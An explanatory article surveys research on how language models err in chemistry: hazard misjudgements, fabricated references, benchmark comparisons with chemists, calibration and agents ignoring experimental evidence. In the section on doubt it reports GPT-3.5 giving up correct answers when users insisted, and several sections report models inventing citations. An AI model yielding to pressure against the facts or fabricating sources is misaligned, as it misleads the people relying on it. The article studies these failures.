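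Futurism reports a ChatGPT answer that no context would excuse. A Reddit user asked for help cleaning some bins, and ChatGPT suggested combining household products that react to give off poisonous chlorine gas.

### How often models get hazards wrong

Such stories can't show how common the errors are. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure them, with more than 30,000 questions and tasks on about 1,700 chemicals, most of them hazardous. Many were yes-or-no questions, such as whether briefly inhaling ethanol is lethal, which it is not. The models tested, including GPT-4o, did not do much better than random guessing, which gets half of such questions wrong.

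Han and colleagues suggest that the names of rare chemicals cause some of the errors, because models split them into fragments of four to six characters that have little chemical meaning. Much of the information about these chemicals is also in restricted-access databases, so it rarely appears in training data. The answer key relied on standard hazard labels, so a correct answer could count as wrong if the records lacked a label. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

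LabSafety Bench, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2026, is closer to laboratory work. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios in which a model has to identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. Models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the scenarios, and none scored above 70% on identifying hazards. The researchers submitted the paper in May 2025, and *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, complains that some of the models were outdated by the time the paper was published.

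Reasoning looked more helpful in a test of newer models. *LABSHIELD* (2026) compared 33 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on safety judgements that a laboratory robot would need to make. Reasoning models were significantly more accurate and more consistent than the others. But a model's score on general multiple-choice safety questions was a poor predictor of its performance in the laboratory, partly because there it had to identify a hazard before it could reason about it.

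Models can also invent hazards. *PolyReal* (2026), a test based on the work of polymer scientists, describes a model that included heating mantles in a fire risk when the picture showed none. Safety documents often mention heating mantles together with reactors, which is apparently why the model added them. False alarms are less dangerous than false reassurance, but they can distract people from a real hazard, and a chemist who sees enough of them may stop reading the warnings.

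### References that do not exist

A fabricated reference cites a publication that does not exist, but it often contains real parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which W. H. Walters and E. I. Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and looked up all 636 references. Of these, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated, often with real authors' names paired with invented titles. The article that an AI wrongly credited to Laura Howes fits this pattern.

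Language models invent references more often on obscure topics. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* also describes a later experiment on mental health research, in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on a well-studied disorder but 28–29% on less familiar ones. The same pattern appeared in chemistry courses at the University of Michigan, where students wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot and had to check every citation. The university library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* reports that citations to high-profile journals such as *Nature* were more likely to be accurate than citations to the chemistry journals that mattered most for the courses.

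Of the 456 citations in the Michigan study, 47% had at least one fabricated element, usually a wrong year, issue or volume. A reader can often find the paper despite these errors. Only 58% of the citations that students confirmed as authentic were relevant to the essay. If the authentic citations were the 53% with nothing fabricated, about three in ten of all the citations were both accurate and relevant.

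The students often spent more than an hour checking, but 49% of their final reports still contained fabricated references. Professional researchers may not be much more careful. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% said they always verified citations from AI, but 42% copied the formatted entries without checking them.

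In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to find out how many invented references reach the scientific literature. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of mostly biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in large databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Titles of real papers can also be missing because of typing errors and gaps in databases, so the researchers used the proportion of missing titles before late 2022, which had been fairly stable, as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. For example, if 1% of titles had been missing before LLMs and 1.4% were missing later, they would attribute 0.4 percentage points to LLMs.

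| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated by LLMs, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few among many real ones, so careless authors who cite almost nothing real can't account for the total. Zhao and colleagues also followed bioRxiv preprints through peer review to publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

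These rates are far lower than Michigan's 47% because researchers choose many of their references without an LLM and remove some of the bad ones, and because the audit counted only titles that don't exist, while the Michigan study also counted wrong dates and volume numbers. None of the four collections specialises in chemistry, so the audit does not give a rate for chemists.

### What tools and databases can fix

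The obvious remedy for a model that can't trace its claims to a source is to give it tools. Coscientist, a system Gabe Gomes helped build, uses GPT-4 to design and carry out experiments. A similar system, ChemCrow, gives GPT-4 access to 18 tools chosen by experts for tasks such as planning syntheses and discovering drugs.

Tools seem to help with simple facts. When Han and colleagues let GPT-4o use Google and Wikipedia on a small sample of their questions about chemical properties, its accuracy improved, but it more often failed to finish within the turn limit.

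But documents can also make answers worse. When the LabSafety Bench researchers gave models passages from official safety guidance, most of the models became less accurate. They think the passages, though correct, distracted the models from important details in the question. *Contextual Distraction* suggests having a model answer first, then look up the guidance and explain any disagreement between the two. This method would keep the model focused on the details of the question, but it needs testing.

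A database should be especially good at catching fabricated references, because a title is either in the catalogue or not. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 bad references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. All 100 had several details wrong, and 66 were entirely invented. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, and that online search did not consistently help. A model can search the web and still write a reference from memory, so software needs to check each finished reference against a catalogue.

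A reference with a link may still be fabricated. In one study that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reviews, 18% of fabricated citations came with a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. Catalogues are also becoming less trustworthy, because Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that exist only as citations in other papers. Toreki feared that something similar would happen with laboratory procedures.

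Databases help less when a model cites a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than fabrication and much harder to detect, because someone has to read the paper. A database might not have protected the man who ate sodium bromide either. A search could have confirmed that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning, but the model would still have needed to prompt him for his intended use.

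## Do the errors show that models lack chemical understanding?

Many skeptics conclude from the errors that LLMs don't understand chemistry, and that when they get something right they are imitating people who do. They argue, roughly, that someone who understood chemistry would not give a carbon atom five bonds, or would at least know when to doubt an answer, whereas LLMs make such errors and show no doubt. Brian O'Neill's remark that ChatGPT had learned how chemistry papers are written is a short version of this argument. Derek Lowe's view that LLMs can't separate convincing errors from correct answers is similar.

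Researchers can judge an LLM's understanding of chemistry the way teachers judge a student's, by checking whether it can handle unfamiliar problems and whether its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question. No chemistry test can settle whether the LLM has any inner sense of what a molecule is.

### Experts make mistakes too

The errors that chemists have collected don't show how often LLMs make mistakes, because few people post the correct answers. Chemists also make mistakes, so a fair test gives chemists and LLMs the same questions.

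ChemBench compared language models with human chemists. It has 2,788 questions, from undergraduate to graduate level, according to *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026). *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with molecules written in SMILES and no pictures. Human chemists answered a subset. The models beat the chemists in every topic, but Chemistry World reported that the models could not reliably apply chemical reasoning.

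The models probably won partly because they cover more of chemistry than any one person does. Chen and colleagues' own test shows how much this breadth matters. Each of its 1,180 questions gives a picture of a molecule or reaction and an observed effect, such as high durability, and asks which of four features, all present in the picture, best explains the effect. The correct explanation comes from a published paper. Eight chemistry experts answered 600 of the questions and averaged 73.3%, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on the same questions.

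On the full set, the scores of GPT-5.4 (78.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.0%) were too close to rank. The best open model, Qwen3-VL, scored 58.8%. ChemVLM, a model built for chemistry, scored only 34.0%, and guessing would score 25%.

The experts got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody would conclude that they don't understand chemistry. So people who understand a subject can still make errors in it. A skeptic can fairly reply that experts make different errors and would never draw a carbon with five bonds. But models now make fewer errors of that kind, since software can read nearly all the structures that the best models write.

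One expert's results support the skeptics more. He was a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, and he noted which questions fell outside his field.

| Questions | Expert | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| In his field (340) | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his field (260) | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All (600) | 71.7% | 76.7% |

He is only one person, and he may have been more likely to say a question was outside his field if he found it hard, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, GPT-5.4 appears to know something about every field, but less than a specialist knows about his own.

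A chemist on the team classified 100 of GPT-5.4's 140 errors as cases where the model identified the right features and had the relevant chemical knowledge, but picked the wrong feature as the main cause. The expert got 60 of those 100 right. Giving the model a description of the features and the chemistry linking each one to the effect corrected few of these errors. It seems to lack a specific part of chemical understanding, the ability to judge which of several real influences matters most.

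### Knowing when to doubt

An expert who makes mistakes is still reliable if he knows where he is likely to make them. The expert in the table got 170 questions wrong, and he had marked about 150 of those as outside his field. A colleague who checked only the marked answers would have caught nearly nine in ten of his errors.

Calibration measures something similar for a model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, but only 70 are right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points, and a chemist who expected 10 errors will run into 30. The model's confidence also has to be lower on the answers that are wrong. If it assigned 70% confidence to all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the chemist wouldn't know which 30 to check.

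The ChemBench team found that models could not accurately evaluate their own performance, which supports the skeptics' claim that models can't tell when they might be wrong. But those first results predate reasoning models, and chemists can look for signs of doubt by asking the same question several times as well as by checking a model's stated confidence. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asked o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, each of their questions five times. It got 33% of them right every time, 29% wrong every time, and the other 38% right only in some runs. Repeating a question would therefore expose many unreliable answers, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

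Chatbots can also abandon a correct answer. Uçar, Lopez-Gazpio and Lopez-Gazpio (2025), in *Evaluating and challenging the reasoning capabilities of generative artificial intelligence*, turned 40 textbook exercises into misleading prompts and gave them to GPT-3.5. An expert judged that 23 of the prompts fooled the model, including eight of the nine about chemical reactions but only six of the 17 about acids and bases. GPT-3.5 suggested adding sodium hydroxide to water to reach a pH of 4, which is impossible because sodium hydroxide is a base and raises the pH above 7. It also explained a theory by "Rockenbucker et al. (2023)", which the researchers had made up.

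Asked for the pH of HCl₃, GPT-3.5 first replied that the formula might be a mistake, because no such compound exists. The user insisted that it did, and GPT-3.5 calculated a pH. In another conversation, it calculated a reasonable pH for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, but changed it when the user objected that acetic acid can't have an acidic pH.

These two cases show GPT-3.5 giving up a right answer without a good reason, not lacking the knowledge to reach it. By contrast, Ralph Stuart had to ask ChatGPT several times before it withdrew a wrong answer about a hazard. The model's persistence didn't depend on whether it was right in either situation. Students also give in to a confident teacher. The researchers designed their prompts to mislead, so 23 out of 40 is not an error rate for ordinary questions, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

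### Whether right answers are imitation

IUPAC names are a good test of the claim that models only imitate chemists, because sounding like a chemist doesn't help a model get a name right. One wrong number gives the name of a different molecule.

Runcie and colleagues gave models the SMILES strings of 100 drug-like molecules and asked them to name the molecules. They accepted any name that software could convert back into the right structure. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, got none right. o3-mini got 10% right at its lowest reasoning setting and 29% at its highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35–44% at its highest settings. Most of the correct names differed from the standard ones in databases, so the models probably worked them out instead of reproducing memorized ones. Across all 816 questions in the test, which also covered tasks such as predicting reactions, reasoning models scored 50–57% at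 their highest settings and non-reasoning models scored 3–7%.

Runcie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can now think about molecular structures, not just talk about them superficially. But they found signs of shortcuts. When they asked how many bonds separated two marked atoms, o3-mini was right 89% of the time with standard SMILES strings, but its score fell by about 40% when they shuffled the order of the atoms, which changes the string but not the molecule. In the standard strings, one marked atom always came first, so the position of the other gave a clue to the distance. When asked to name molecules, o3-mini got about as many right from shuffled strings as from standard ones, but it named only 16 correctly from both. Some of that difference may be chance, because its answers vary between runs, but a chemist who had worked out a structure would get the same answer whichever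 atom came first.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they understand chemistry. Runcie and colleagues think it resembles a human chemist's, while Hocky and White say it usually differs greatly from how a person would solve the same problem. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports research by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others in which models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps still reached right answers. Chemists have also found that models can give right answers with unsound explanations.

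Another approach is to test whether models can work out the structure of a molecule they haven't been shown. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models the structure of one molecule and described in words how to change it into another, without giving the second molecule's name or SMILES string. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked for the second molecule's structure, the models were right 86–100% of the time, depending on the model and task. All four got every mirror image right. These results are hard to explain as imitation of chemists' prose.

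The models did much worse when they had to predict how the hidden molecule would behave. Mirror-image molecules can smell different. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Su and colleagues told GPT-5.5 what one mirror image smelled like and asked about the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.994 when the two smells overlapped and 0.061 when they didn't. On two sets of potential drugs, Claude Opus 4.8 was right every time the two molecules had the same activity and wrong every time they differed, as if it had copied the first molecule's answer. When the researchers gave models false information about the first molecule, many of the predictions changed to match.

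Copying from a similar molecule is somewhat reasonable, since drug chemists also expect similar molecules to behave alike. The researchers had chosen the drug pairs so that half of them differed, and a chemist who trusted the false information would have gone wrong too. The stronger evidence against the models is that, although they could work out what a molecule looks like, they predicted its behavior poorly even when they had the full structure and no other molecule to copy from. On the two drug tasks, where guessing gets about 50%, they scored between 31% and 61%. Their predictions of reaction yields were off by 32 to 56 percentage points on average, while always guessing the average yield would have been off by 22.

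### Harder questions and newer models

Low scores on difficult questions are weaker evidence than they seem that models lack chemical understanding. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote 203 questions, mainly on organic chemistry, in 50 groups, many of which build up to harder questions. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, four DeepSeek models (R1, V3.1, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale), Qwen3-235B, Ring-1T and Ling-1T. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 27.8% of the marks, followed by GPT-5 with 21.5%.

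The human "experts" in Hu and colleagues' study were chemistry majors at top universities, and they scored 36.3%. If low scores were enough to prove a lack of chemical understanding, these students would lack understanding too.

The test has a separate depth score, which rewards models for finishing a whole group of linked questions. It multiplies the marks for each group by sin³(πω/2), where ω is the share of the group the model completed. This factor is 1 for a finished group but only about 0.35 for a half-finished one. Gemini 3 Pro's depth score of 10.7% looks worse than it is, because only 23 of the 50 groups count towards depth but Hu and colleagues divide by a total based on all 50, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%. The marking instructions could also be harsh. They gave no credit to an answer that brought in a true idea unless the question or the reference answer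 had suggested it.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to SMILES. Differences in scores on questions that required a SMILES string account for about 82% of the variation in the models' total scores. Given a compound's common name, the models wrote the correct string only 29–57% of the time, but the reasoning models answered about 90% of simple questions about compounds' properties correctly. The models might therefore understand the chemistry but give wrong answers because they write SMILES badly.

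Hu and colleagues got that 90% with simple questions whose answers are in standard databases, whereas Su and colleagues found poor predictions when they asked for experimental results on molecules that few people have written about. One would expect this difference from O'Neill's remark.

Hu and colleagues tested no models released in 2026. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on competition-level problems with several linked parts, giving credit for each correct point. It scored 23.2% when it had to solve a whole problem at once, and 28.8% and 30.4% in two versions where it solved one part at a time. In one of those versions, it received the correct answer to the previous part. That barely helped, so most of its errors must have come from the individual parts rather than from mistakes carried forward.

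The newest models do better on some tasks. In *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them drawings of 300 molecules and asked for the position of every atom in space. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5; Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max; and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models could write code, look at their structures from different angles and use software to adjust them. Software then checked the bonds and handedness of each structure, so a plausible description would not have counted as a correct answer. The best model built 76.0% of the molecules correctly and the worst 25.0%.

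Only 29 of the molecules were solved by all nine models. The models averaged 18.2 percentage points lower on molecules containing metals, which made up two-thirds of the set and often have bonds that SMILES can't properly represent. Some of the failures may be the researchers' fault, because their instructions asked for "all explicit hydrogens" when they wanted every hydrogen, including those that chemists leave out of drawings.

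### Learning from experiments

Chemists also need to change their minds when an experiment contradicts them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in autonomous LLM agents. They ran agents built from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times across eight kinds of task. In one, an agent had to identify the ions in a simulated solution by running tests on a limited sample.

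The researchers analysed 619 of the runs in detail, according to Science News. In 68% of these, the agent at least once gathered a result and did not use it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in only 26% did it revise a belief that evidence had refuted. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

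The 68% figure calls for some caution, partly because it includes tasks such as setting up a molecular simulation, where the agent mostly has to follow a procedure and may have little to revise. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on those tasks, compared with 60% on tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses. One of the tasks involved electrical circuits rather than chemistry. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models they were testing, to label the steps in each run.

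But 60% is still bad, and it affected the results. On the chemical analysis task and another that involved working out structures from spectra, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts. Showing it the first steps of a successful run didn't help, and it improved only when it had nearly the whole solution. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, these failures are stronger evidence for the skeptics than any collection of wrong answers, because a gap in training can't explain why an agent fails when it has the evidence in front of it.

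Some chemists think the gap in training matters more. In an online forum, an anonymous polymer chemist argued that chemists develop an intuition in the laboratory that they don't get from formal education. If a mixture that should be uniform turns brown, it may contain particles that scatter light, and an experienced chemist throws it away. The polymer chemist thought researchers should stop asking LLMs to count the signals in an NMR spectrum and instead ask them why a particular solution has turned pink.

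It is a good suggestion for a test. Published papers leave out much of what goes wrong in a laboratory, so a model trained on text will have read little about it. But this would show that models lack some of what chemists know, not that they understand nothing. A theoretical chemist with no experience of failed reactions can still understand chemistry. Experience may also help with problems in the literature. Chen and colleagues took all their questions from published papers, and their expert still beat GPT-5.4 easily in his own field.

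### The optimists' record

Hocky and White's experience is a reason to be careful about treating an error as a sign of a permanent limit, as skeptics often do. In August 2021, a journal editor told them that the benefits of LLMs for chemists were "not sufficiently clear" to interest enough readers. When they later graded their predictions from that time, they marked two as wrong, and both had been too pessimistic. They had expected chemists to need great skill in wording prompts and the cost of the models to limit their use. They also had not predicted reasoning models.

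They also remember that the early models often had the right idea but carried it out incorrectly. ChatGPT later solved a biochemistry problem that the models in their earlier tests had failed, even from a vague description. If a model can have the right idea and still write the wrong answer, a wrong answer doesn't prove that it didn't know how to approach the problem.

Hocky and White were grading their own predictions, most of which were about how useful LLMs would become rather than whether they understand chemistry. They still want experts involved in every project, because it takes deep knowledge to notice that a result is correct but not the best available. They expect LLMs to produce novel ideas regularly, but think a change on the scale of quantum mechanics would take far longer, because the models get worse as tasks get longer and some discoveries have taken people decades.
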